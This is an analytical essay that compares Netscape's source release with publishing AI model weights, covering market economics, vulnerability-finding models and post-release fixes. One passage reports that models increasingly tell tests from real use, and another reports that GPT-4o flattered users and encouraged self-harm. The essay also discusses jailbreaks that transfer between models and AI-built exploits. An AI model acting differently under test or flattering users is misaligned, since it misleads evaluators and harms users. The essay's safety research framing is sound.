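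Most figures from 1999 onward come from StatMarket, a service that counted visitors to websites whose owners had installed its free tracking tool. WebSideStory's *Microsoft Takes a Two-to-One Lead in Browser War* (1999) puts the count at more than 13 million visitors a day across 40,000 sites, and InternetNews' *IE Continues To Outpace Netscape* puts it at nearly 50 million in 2002. The owners chose to take part, so their sites may not have been typical. Bekker (2002), in *WebSideStory*, and BetaNews' *IE 6 Adoption Soars, Netscape Use Plummets* (2002) reported StatMarket's later results. The December 2002 figures are from OneStat, a Dutch firm, as reported in Silicon Republic's *Explorer retains massive lead in browser war* (2002), and the 2004 figures are from InternetNews' *Another Slide in IE's Market Share* (2004).

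| Date | Netscape | Internet Explorer | Measurement or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | over 80% | about 5% | Microsoft's estimates |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
| September 1997 | | | Microsoft releases Internet Explorer 4 |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft's estimates |
| March 31, 1998 | | | Netscape publishes its source code |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |
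| October 26, 1998 | | | Mozilla begins the rewrite |
| March 1, 1999 | 31% | 67% | StatMarket |
| March 1999 | | | Microsoft releases Internet Explorer 5 |
| November 14, 2000 | | | Netscape 6 appears |
| August 2001 | 13% | 87% | StatMarket |
| March 2002 | 7% | | StatMarket |
| August 2002 | 3.4% | 96% | StatMarket |
| December 2002 | 3% | 95% | OneStat (Mozilla: 1.1%) |
| June 2004 | 3.5%, with Mozilla | | WebSideStory |
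| October 2004 | 6.0%, with Mozilla | | WebSideStory |

### Before and after the source release

By November 1997, four months before the release, Netscape had lost at least 25 percentage points of browser share, about a third of what it would lose by August 2002.

Netscape was doing even worse among new users. According to Microsoft's data, 39 per cent of the people who started browsing in the second half of 1997 used Netscape, and 57 per cent used Internet Explorer. The judge explained that this mattered because a browser's overall share drifts towards its share of new use. Suppose 100 people browse the web and 55 of them use Netscape. Another 100 people join, and 38 of them use Netscape. It now has 93 users out of 200, or 46.5 per cent, although nobody has switched. As more people join and existing users replace their computers, its share approaches 38 per cent. Netscape's real share of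 new internet connections was 38 per cent by February 1998. If that had continued, Netscape would have suffered more than half of its eventual fall even without publishing its source code.

After the release, Netscape's share of new use hardly changed. In AdKnowledge's data, it was 40 per cent between the first and third quarters of 1998, slightly higher than before. AdKnowledge's method favoured Netscape, so the small rise means little. Making the browser free that January doesn't seem to have helped much either.

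Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, disputed how far Netscape had fallen by then. He presented a survey in which Netscape's share held steady at about 55 per cent through the first three quarters of 1997, while AdKnowledge's data showed it falling from 75 to 56 per cent. The judge gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions or didn't know the answers, and because Microsoft's own executives still believed that Netscape had once had more than 80 per cent.

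Netscape's share seems to have fallen further than forecasts from 1998 predicted. That February, Microsoft's best model predicted that Internet Explorer would have a 60 to 68 per cent share in early 2001. In November, AOL's directors read a forecast that Netscape would have 35 to 40 per cent by late 2000. According to StatMarket, it had about 12 or 13 per cent in 2001, some 25 points below that forecast. Part of the gap may come from differences in measurement, because less than four months after AOL's directors saw the forecast, StatMarket already put Netscape's share at 31 per cent. Measurement may also explain part of the steep drop between August 1998 and March 1999, because the source of the figures changes from one firm to another in that period.

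### How people got their browsers

Most people used whatever browser came with their computer or their internet subscription. Microsoft forbade computer manufacturers to remove Internet Explorer from Windows. In January 1998 a Microsoft manager divided the 15 major manufacturers' sales into 60 categories, such as one company's notebooks, and counted four in which Navigator still shipped.

AOL, the largest internet provider, agreed in March 1996 to promote Internet Explorer almost exclusively in return for a place on the Windows desktop. Over the year to January 1998, the share of its subscribers whose AOL software included Internet Explorer rose from 34 to 92 per cent. AOL kept to the agreement even after it decided to buy Netscape, because its executives wanted to keep their place in Windows. They estimated that if AOL gave its subscribers Netscape's browser instead, that change alone would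 move the market from about 50/50 to 65/35 in Netscape's favour.

Internet Explorer also had to be good enough. Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on it and expanded its team from five or six developers in early 1995 to over a thousand in 1999. By late 1996, the judge found, the average user couldn't see much difference between the two browsers. But he didn't think Microsoft won because its browser was better. Internet Explorer's growth sped up months before version 4 became the first to beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews. An internal Microsoft review in 1998 called that version "fundamentally not compelling".

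In his *Conclusions of Law* (2000), which Scoop published, the judge held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly and tied its browser to Windows. He did not find that its deals with other companies were unlawful exclusive dealing, though he had found that they moved many users to Microsoft's browser. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the monopoly ruling but sent the tying question back for reconsideration.

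Economists reached a similar view. Bresnahan and Yin (2005), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices*, found that distribution with new computers affected both which brand of browser people used and whether they had the newest version more than technical improvements did. Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, a preliminary draft, then asked why people kept the version they were given. They compared the browsers people said they had with the ones they actually had, and treated mistakes as a sign that someone hadn't looked into the alternatives. They concluded that the effort of finding out about new versions mattered far more than the effort of downloading them. Their study covers upgrades within a brand, but people who don't know which version they have are unlikely to be comparing brands carefully.

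### The missing release

Netscape's browser share fell from 31 per cent in March 1999 to about 12 per cent in early 2001. Because of the rewrite, its latest major version for nearly all of that time dated from 1997, while Microsoft released Internet Explorer 5. This very likely lost Netscape some users. But every new Windows computer also came with Internet Explorer during those years, and the share figures aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

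Netscape 6 was a poor product, so we can't infer from its failure how a good one would have done in 1999. BetaNews noted that Netscape's share had held at 12 per cent for over a year before it dropped to 7 per cent in March 2002. Netscape 6 may have stopped the fall for a while, or the remaining users may simply have been loyal. Internet Explorer 6 reached 30 per cent of all use within seven months of its release.

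The closest thing to a test came in 2004, when the combined share of Netscape's and Mozilla's browsers rose from 3.5 to 6.0 per cent between June and October, even though Microsoft still included Internet Explorer with Windows. Firefox, still in pre-release versions, had about half of the October share. A good browser could therefore win some people over despite the bundling, which suggests that a good version 5.0 would have kept some of Netscape's users.

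The source release probably had a much smaller effect. It delayed version 5.0 by taking programmers off it for a winter, but nobody used the code to take Netscape's customers. Netscape lost them to Microsoft, whose browser was closed source, and the two companies together still had 98 per cent of the market in March 1999, a year after the release.

### From users to maintenance

Losing users threatened the safety of Netscape's browser because income from users helped to pay the people who maintained it. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that another copy of a browser cost almost nothing to supply, but Netscape still had to earn back what it had spent on development. After it stopped charging for the browser, Netscape relied on it to bring visitors to its website, so fewer users still meant less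 income. AOL closed the browser division 11 months after StatMarket put Netscape's share at 3.4 per cent. The low share may not have caused the closure, but it can't have made the division easier to defend.

Having users doesn't guarantee maintenance either. After Internet Explorer 6 won nearly the whole market, Microsoft went five years without releasing another major version.

### Whether publishing weights costs a developer customers

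Nobody could have made much money selling Netscape's unfinished code in April 1998. An AI developer that publishes its weights, however, gives other companies a finished model that they can run on their own servers and sell to the developer's customers.

Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* describes a commodity market in which three companies can each make ten units of the same product, at $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units, so the price settles at about $20. The first company makes $10 a unit, the second $5 and the third nothing. If we add to the original example that the product is a model the second company trained and the first downloaded, the second company makes $50 and has to pay for the training out of it, while the first makes $100 and has no training costs. A developer in the second company's position needs licence fees, cheaper servers or some other product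 to sell.

People do use open-weight models. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, in spring 2026. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly requests on August 3, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter's figures don't include companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic, or show how much of the money reaches the developer that trained the model.

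In the developer survey Mozilla ran with SlashData, 79 per cent of respondents used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both, so adopting an open model often doesn't mean leaving a closed one. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to end up in a finished product. The difficulties respondents named included the cost of computing (27 per cent) and keeping the model maintained and updated (24 per cent). A developer that gives away its weights can still sell help with these problems, though a cloud company can sell the same help.

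Open-weight models are often cheaper, but by widely varying amounts. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If K3 uses twice as many output tokens for the same job, the saving on output disappears. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi reports that K3 cost more to run than Anthropic's Fable on one set of word puzzles. The investor Tomasz Tunguz said that in July the typical leading open-weight model was about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 per cent cheaper.

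Moonshot had little to lose at first by letting others host K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of announcing the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Other companies could serve the customers it was turning away, and Moonshot could ask them for a share of the revenue. A developer with idle servers would give up more by letting others host its model.

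Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, then announced in July that it would release those of Qwen 3.8 Max. thezvi guesses that Alibaba's models weren't good enough to compete as closed products, in which case Alibaba would lose few paying customers by publishing them. Stratechery suspects that Alibaba changed course because of a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open AI. If so, we can learn little about customers from the change.

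### Dean Ball's argument about investment

A release can also take customers from other developers. On July 17, 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who previously worked on AI policy in the White House, posted six observations about K3, all reprinted by thezvi. In the third, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI down, and concluded that they "deter further AI capex", or capital spending on things like data centres.

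In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Ball argued that developers have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Suppose a closed developer spends $3 billion training a model that earns $500 million a month above its running costs while it leads. The model must lead for six months to recover the training cost. If a free model that is nearly as good arrives after four months, and the developer has to cut its price to cover only running costs, the developer is still $1 billion short. Investors who expect this will put less into the next model. Ball thought that governments might eventually have to pay for AI as a public service, an outcome he called a "dystopian hellscape".

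Microsoft's free browser had put Netscape in a similar position. But that browser was closed-source, so in Ball's argument the open-weight developer corresponds to Microsoft and OpenAI to Netscape.

Some replies were about what "slowing AI down" means. Chizhik reports that Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that the claim holds only if we measure how fast models are developed and ignore how fast people put AI to use. Ball accepted that open models spread AI quickly, but said he meant progress at the frontier. Aran Nayebi, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, disagreed about the frontier too. In a reply quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, he argued that open weights speed up AI because science "thrives in the open".

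Stratechery challenged the economics, arguing that demand for the best models still exceeded the computing power available to run them, and that Anthropic and OpenAI probably had some of the lowest costs for work of that quality. As use grew, they could charge less and still pay for training. This seems a good reason to doubt that K3 would soon stop investment, but it depends on the closed companies keeping their lead or their lower costs. Share prices fell after the K3 announcement, Google's by 4.4 per cent in a day, though thezvi compared this to the 2025 panic over DeepSeek, which had soon looked silly.

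Lambert accepted most of Ball's economics but drew the opposite conclusion. He agreed that open models leave closed developers with less profit to reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money, though OpenAI and Anthropic are still among the most valuable companies in the world. He thought slower progress would be good because it would give people more time to deal with the problems new capabilities bring.

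If Ball and Lambert are right, an open-weight release could give everyone more time to prepare while making a closed developer's own safety position worse, because that developer would have less money for all its work, including finding and fixing flaws. But neither gave figures for safety spending, and their exchange contains no evidence that a weights release has cut any developer's safety budget. Managers can protect safety staff when revenue falls, or neglect safety even when revenue is rising. Moonshot had more customers than it could serve in July, yet thezvi found almost nothing about risks in its technical announcement of K3.

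## Whether openness helps find flaws

Eric Raymond believed that a program with enough readers has no difficult bugs, because a fault that baffles the person who wrote it will be obvious to someone else, and more readers will find it sooner. In *Epilog*, he recalled expecting Netscape's release to be a "large-scale, real-world test" of open development. It was a poor test of this claim, because few outsiders worked on the code in the first year, and by then the project was replacing most of it.

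Raymond's argument covers only volunteers who report the flaws they find. Attackers can read published code too, and if openness helps volunteers find flaws, it presumably also helps criminals, who would keep them secret.

### Anderson's model

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He based his argument on a model engineers use to predict how reliable software becomes with testing.

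The model treats testing as a random search. If each test has a small chance *r* of triggering a particular bug, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* tests is e^(−*rt*). A thousand tests will almost certainly expose a bug that one test in a hundred triggers, but they will almost certainly miss a bug that only one test in a million triggers.

The program's failure rate *F* is the chance that the next test fails. To calculate it, take each bug the program started with, multiply its *r* by its chance of having survived, and add up the results:

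*F* = Σ *r* e^(−*rt*)

Anderson's main result is that for a large program this sum is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Part of the reason is that the failure rate *F* only falls as people remove bugs, so in *t* tests they must have found at least *t* × *F* of them. They can't have found more than *N*, the number the program started with, so *F* can't be higher than *N*/*t*.

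It is harder to show that *F* doesn't drop far below a limit of this kind, and Anderson only sketches the proof. The proof assumes that bugs come in every degree of rarity, so after testing removes the common ones, slightly rarer ones always remain. Suppose a program has as many bugs triggered by one test in 1,000 to 10,000 as by one in 10,000 to 100,000. Then the number of bugs with a rate near *r* is proportional to 1/*r*. This cancels the *r* in the sum, and adding up *K*e^(−*rt*) over all values of *r* gives *K*/*t*.

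Progress is therefore slow, with testers having to double the total hours of testing to halve the failure rate. If *K* is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once every 10,000 hours.

Now suppose that people without the source code take *λ* times as long to find a bug. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software. The table assumes that *λ* is 4 and that the defenders do 10,000 hours of testing in each case.

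| Who can read the source | What the defenders' testing is worth | Time an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,500 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 40,000 hours |

When neither side has the source, the defenders find only as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,500 hours with it, so more bugs remain. An attacker with the source could find one of these in 2,500 hours. Without it, the attacker also takes four times as long, so the search again takes 10,000 hours. The two effects cancel for any value of *λ*.

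A software company that keeps its source secret would like to be in the last row, because its own staff can read the code. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear, because a company might have dozens of people test a product with the source and then tens of thousands of outsiders try a test version without it. Fifty employees who each work four times as fast as an outsider do as much testing as 200 outsiders, which is only 1% of what 20,000 outsiders do.

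### What breaks the tie

The model assumes that bugs are numerous and independent of one another, that testers come across them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think these assumptions held in the real world. He compared his result to a theorem that every well-designed auction raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Governments that sold mobile phone licences under slightly different rules nevertheless got very different prices. The theorem was useful because economists could learn from it which conditions to check.

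One condition, that flaws are fixed immediately, often isn't met, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software which found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them.

Testing is also not random in practice, because volunteers mostly fix what irritates them and reading old code is boring. Anderson doubted that volunteers would study Linux's smart-card drivers as closely as a hostile government might. Publishing code lets people examine it, but its security depends on how closely they actually do.

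Bugs that are hard to find favour attackers in any case. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, but there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

Other conditions favour open source. Programmers may write more carefully if they know strangers will read their work, which would lower *K*. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and therefore far more accidental testers. He inferred that better code or better bug reports compensated for Linux's smaller number of testers. The comparison is suggestive, but it assumes that the number of reported flaws is a fair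 measure of how many exist.

Anderson wanted someone to study a program that had split into an open version and a closed one. Netscape's browser nearly became one. In 1998 Netscape was still updating version 4 privately while the public worked on version 5.0, which came from much the same code. But the rewrite soon replaced most of the public code, so later differences between the two versions could have come from the new design as easily as from openness.

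### Counting a browser's flaws

Comparing Firefox with Internet Explorer is harder still, because the two browsers had different code, very different numbers of users and different companies behind them. Their published flaw counts aren't comparable either. Companies don't have to give public identifiers to flaws their own staff find, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that some browser makers never do. Mozilla does, but it used to group them, and three entries for Firefox 150 covered a total of 316 bugs.

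Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate notice for each memory-safety bug its staff find. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that bug counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. A company that searches hard and publishes everything can look worse than one that does neither.

Mozilla also pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its programme grew out of one that Netscape started in 1995, while the browser's source was still secret, so a company doesn't need to publish its code to run one. Open source makes flaws easier to find, though, and may attract people who would not bother with a compiled program.

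By 2026 the programme's success was causing problems. Outsiders were sending in more duplicates, and some were racing to report bugs that Mozilla's automated tools were about to find anyway. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that Mozilla would reserve new bugs for those tools for seven days, and would pay only for reports with a simple test that reproduced the problem. Mozilla wanted to pay people for original research its tools couldn't do, but within weeks there was much less of that research left to do.

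### Claude reads Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic spent two weeks early in 2026 using their model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox. They chose Firefox because it was complicated and unusually well tested. They first asked the model to find old flaws in old versions, and it did surprisingly well. But those flaws might have been in its training data, so they moved on to the current version, where any flaw it found would be new.

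After twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory error in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. While the researchers checked and submitted that error, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. The researchers eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, according to Anthropic. Twenty-two were security vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) lists 14 as high severity, seven as moderate and one as low. The 14 equalled almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

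Mozilla then built its own system for searching the code. It had tried earlier models, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. The new system told a model that a particular file contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. The system then ran the test, and if nothing went wrong in the browser, the model had to revise its theory or give it up. Staff still had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug was and write a fix.

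Mozilla used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws, all of which it fixed in Firefox 150 that April. It later rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had suggested that many were minor, since the official notice credited Claude with only three, but those three came from Anthropic's earlier work, and the 271 were in the notice's grouped entries.

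A high rating means that something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger the flaw. The flaw alone may not be enough to take over a computer, because Firefox handles each website in a restricted process called a sandbox. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take control of that process and another to get out of it. Mozilla assumes that any flaw might work in a real attack, and spends its time finding more flaws rather than testing each one.

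Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, about a tenth of the total but still more than Mozilla had fixed from all sources in a typical month the year before. Outsiders were still finding flaws, but Mozilla was finding far more with the machines it ran.

### What the machines change

One of these bugs had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A third was in the code that lays out tables, where the browser stored a row count in a 16-bit field. A page with more than 65,535 rows, the most that field can hold, could get past the overflow check. Mozilla had tested this code for years with fuzzers, programs that feed software strange input to see what breaks.

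Anyone could have read that code in all that time, so Raymond's claim looks weak here. A defender could reply that few people ever examined the code containing the bugs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* supports this reply, because Mozilla's engineers had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. There were too few such researchers, and their time was too expensive. Anderson's point about attention seems to explain the old bugs better than a lack of skill does.

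Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of skilled labour finding one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. It concludes that if machines make every flaw easy to find, defenders can remove them all, because "the defects are finite". Anderson's extreme example gives this some support. If defenders searched for ten billion hours, only about 45 of the million bugs would be left, and an attacker would need about 22 million hours to find one.

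But attackers can buy computing time too, and programmers keep adding code with new bugs. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified another 81 flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

Public code also lets attackers find flaws without searching it from scratch. Every repair to Firefox appears in public before most users receive it, and the repair shows where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 access to such repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model could turn them into a working attack on the current release for about $1,000 in computing, and that it succeeded against all six releases the researchers tried.

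The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000, according to the Russian site Linux.org.ru. Most of Chrome's code is also public, so publishing source doesn't by itself make a browser this easy to attack. But the failure doesn't prove that Chrome is safe from a better model.

Firefox's openness helped at the start. Anthropic could begin without asking permission, and Mozilla received 22 vulnerability reports it had not commissioned. The much larger number of finds in April depended less on openness. Mozilla's own staff ran the model on Mozilla's own code, and a company with secret source could do the same if it had access to the model. This makes the last row of the table more realistic than it was in 2002. Fifty employees could not match 20,000 outsiders then, but a company can now run thousands of copies of a model on code that nobody else can see.

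The advantage of secrecy might still be small. If models become as good at reading compiled programs as they are at reading source, *λ* falls to 1, and it hardly matters who has the source. Either way, the argument that a company needs to publish its code to get enough readers is weaker than it was.

Some of Firefox's protection came from its design, and reading the code could not have provided it. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the more privileged part of the browser. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla locked those objects against changes. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the models had repeatedly tried the same kind of escape and failed.

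### What the weights reveal

Researchers have white-box access to a model when they can see and change its internal calculations, which a server normally hides. They can usually retrain it too. Publishing the weights gives this access to anyone with a powerful enough computer.

Access to the weights is especially useful when a model behaves differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A tester who sees a model refuse a request through a server can't easily tell whether it would have refused a real user. Someone with the weights can look for an internal pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and ask the question again. If the refusal disappears, the original result was misleading,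 and if it remains, the result is more believable, though the tester may have suppressed the wrong pattern.

White-box access can also help researchers explain a fault that testers have already seen. Wang and colleagues edited a GPT-J model in 2025, and anyone questioning it could have noticed that it misplaced the Pyramids. The researchers examined the model's internals and traced such errors to excessive attention to the subject they had edited, which led them to their remedy. They had caused the fault themselves, but researchers can investigate accidental faults in the same way.

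Retraining also shows whether a safeguard does more than make the model refuse. A model may refuse to discuss a dangerous subject because it lacks the knowledge or because training taught it to decline, and the answers look alike. A little further training can separate the two cases, since it may undo the refusals but can't quickly supply a large body of missing knowledge.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews work from 2025 in which developers removed material from the training data before training began. Removing whole scientific fields seemed to produce safeguards that lasted through later training, but removing narrower topics did not, nor did removing toxic text to instil good behaviour. A developer can run these tests privately, but outsiders need some way to retrain the model to check the developer's findings. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning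 through their servers, and researchers have found weaknesses that way too.

The same review credits the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and test the model with the tools an attacker would use.

People can find many important flaws without access to a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found just by talking to it that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version.

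### Why the tie does not carry over to weights

Reading a model's weights still reveals much less than reading a browser's source code. Mozilla expects to run out of bugs to find in Firefox partly because people designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about whether each one was correct. Nobody designed a model's weights that way. There is also no list of what a large model is supposed to do in every situation, so it's hard to say what finding all its flaws would mean.

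Anderson's result also depends on people removing bugs as they find them. When a volunteer finds a flaw in a browser, the next attacker's job gets harder once users install the fix. But a flaw in a downloaded copy of a model remains unless the person who has the copy chooses to replace it. If white-box access makes flaws four times as easy to find, attackers find them four times as fast, and defenders' discoveries don't slow them down in the old copies.

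The developer can use what defenders find to improve the next model, and companies that run the current one can add filters. But these benefits arrive later, or reach only some users, while an attacker can use a flaw the day it is found. Openness therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders for a given set of published weights, though it could easily help defenders more for the developer's later models.

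The comparison would change for a model that nobody could do much harm with, because outside scrutiny would be nearly all gain. A flaw that makes a small model invent quotations, for example, is a nuisance, but there is little reason to worry about criminals finding it first.

### Flaws in open models and their closed relatives

A flaw in an open-weight model may also exist in the closed models its developer sells. Companies reuse training data, methods and sometimes an earlier model's weights, so two models from one developer can share an unnoticed weakness. When a company sells access to the same model it has published, as Z.ai does with GLM-5.3, the two versions differ only in any filters the company adds on its own servers.

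Researchers have known since 2023 that some prompts developed to defeat the safeguards of open models also work on closed models from other developers, though the success rate varies enormously between models. A developer can therefore be vulnerable to these attacks even if it publishes nothing.

Publishing a close relative of a closed model probably makes the closed model easier to attack. Attackers can practise on the open model privately for as long as necessary and try the closed one only at the end. If they practised on the developer's servers, they would leave a record, and the developer might close their accounts. The developer's filters may still stop the final attempt, but the developer gets no early warning.

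Netscape's release carried a similar risk. When Netscape published the source code for an early version 5.0, most of its users were running version 4, which was closed but shared much of the same code. A flaw that someone found in the public code could well have been in the browser that millions of people were using. Netscape could also benefit from this overlap, because a volunteer who reported such a flaw was helping with both versions.

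An AI developer benefits in the same way. If outsiders find that its open model fails in a certain kind of conversation, it can test its closed models for the same failure and retrain them before anyone complains. It is hard to know how often this happens, because companies rarely explain why they changed a closed model. There is more evidence about flaws that pass from a base model to the models built on it. Tse and colleagues list flaws inherited from popular open models among the main accident risks of open weights, since a bias or weakness in one base model can turn up in many products.

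### Giving access to selected researchers

A developer can let chosen outsiders study a model's internal values without publishing the weights. They could work on the developer's computers, which would log what they did, and the developer could end their access if something went wrong.

Even open-source projects limit access to some information. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source, and the browser is still considered open even though Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports of security bugs private for several months after fixing them, to give people who are slow to update more time. It made an exception for a dozen of the bugs it found with AI, to persuade other projects to start searching.

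The weakness of selected access is that the developer might choose friendly researchers, forbid them to publish or give them too little time. Anderson had often dealt with companies that did not want to hear about flaws. He once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before he published it, and the company spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. In February 2003 Citibank went to court to stop him and two colleagues from discussing weaknesses in cash machines. They published their report before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

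A small group of testers also misses things. Anderson pointed out that a program can seem reliable after one person has tested it thoroughly, then show several new bugs when a second person tries it. He also thought that evaluators paid by a company were often much worse at finding flaws than the students and competitors who attacked the product after its release. A developer that relies on selected access would need a fairly large and varied group of testers, including some who would like to embarrass it.

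Publishing weights doesn't guarantee that a variety of researchers will examine them, because most researchers study a few popular families of models. A less popular developer might get more useful scrutiny by paying twenty good researchers and giving them computers than by publishing its weights.

For a model that could do serious harm, it seems better to start by giving access to selected researchers, provided they may publish their findings after a fixed period. *Open Technical Problems* similarly recommends more work on staged releases, in which a developer offers partial access and watches for surprises while it can still change its plans, before it publishes the weights.

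The stages of a release have to be long enough to be useful. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Anthropic's researchers took about two weeks to find their 22 flaws in Firefox, and people were still finding more nine months later.

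## Whether flaws can be fixed after release

After AI models found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, Mozilla could fix them and send the repaired browser to existing users. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish corrected weights, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

### How a repair reaches Firefox users

On October 8, 2024, the security company ESET told Mozilla that attackers were using a previously unknown flaw in Firefox. Damien Schaeffer of ESET had discovered it, according to Security Affairs' *Mozilla issued an urgent Firefox update to fix an actively exploited flaw*. The browser kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, so an attacker could put other data there and take control of the process that displays a web page. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes* (2024), engineers gathered within an hour, took apart ESET's sample of the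 attack to see how it worked, and shipped a fix in 25 hours. They had needed only 21 hours at a hacking contest earlier that year, but that time they knew when the attack was coming and received a full explanation of it.

Attackers already knew about that flaw. When somebody reports one privately, Mozilla tries to keep it quiet until users have the fix, which is difficult because it develops its software in public. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* tells programmers to leave words such as "security" and "exploitable" out of the note that accompanies a patch. If they have to try the patch on a public test server, they can mix it with other work or pretend it makes the browser faster. Mozilla also used to hold back every test that showed how to trigger a flaw. It now advises doing so only when the flaw is unusually hard to work out from the patch, because AI tools often make the precaution not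 worth the effort.

Hiding a patch was difficult even before those tools existed. In 2011, each Firefox patch carried the number of the bug it fixed. Anyone could look up that number, and if Mozilla refused access to the report, the patch was probably a security fix. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) found that an attacker could have spotted unreleased security patches this way on 260 of 300 days of Firefox 3's development. After Mozilla made its patch descriptions vaguer, a program could still search for security patches using details such as who had written them.

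Other open-source projects have the same problem. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 recorded flaws with patches on GitHub. In 97.1 per cent of cases, the patch was public before the flaw was announced, by a median of 18 days. Keeping source code closed doesn't stop patches from revealing flaws. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only the old and new compiled versions of programs. The best agent recovered the flaw in 88 per cent of tasks and built a working attack in 20 per cent.

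If Mozilla can't hide a patch for long, it has to get the patch to users sooner. Until May 2026 it published a major version every four weeks and scheduled one smaller update in between, so a finished fix could wait up to two weeks for a scheduled release, or one week on average. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced a change to weekly releases, which halves both waits. TechSpot reported that Mozilla also planned to publish major versions every two weeks from September, as an experiment.

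Users still have to install the update. Firefox downloads it and asks them to restart, but some people leave a browser open for weeks. In the 2011 study, the share of users on a new version levelled off near 80 per cent after about ten days. Updating may well be faster now. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at about 200 million a month. If updating isn't faster, a fifth of them, or about 40 million people, would still have a known flaw ten days after a fix is released.

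About 6 per cent of Firefox's desktop users can't install the newest version because their version of Windows is older than Windows 10. Mozilla put the October 2024 fix into two older lines of the browser as well as the current one, so people still using those lines could get it too.

Publishing the source code doesn't weaken this system much. Mozilla can't update browsers that outsiders build from the code, but most Firefox users run the version that Mozilla built. Netscape likewise kept its connection to its users after releasing its code in March 1998.

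### How a repair reaches the users of a model

Suppose a researcher discovers that an open-weight model recommends ten times the safe dose of a common medicine if someone phrases the question a certain way. The developer can keep the report private, fine-tune the model on correct answers, retest it for other changes, and upload new weights. Companies that host the model can then switch to the new version, which gives all their customers the fix at once.

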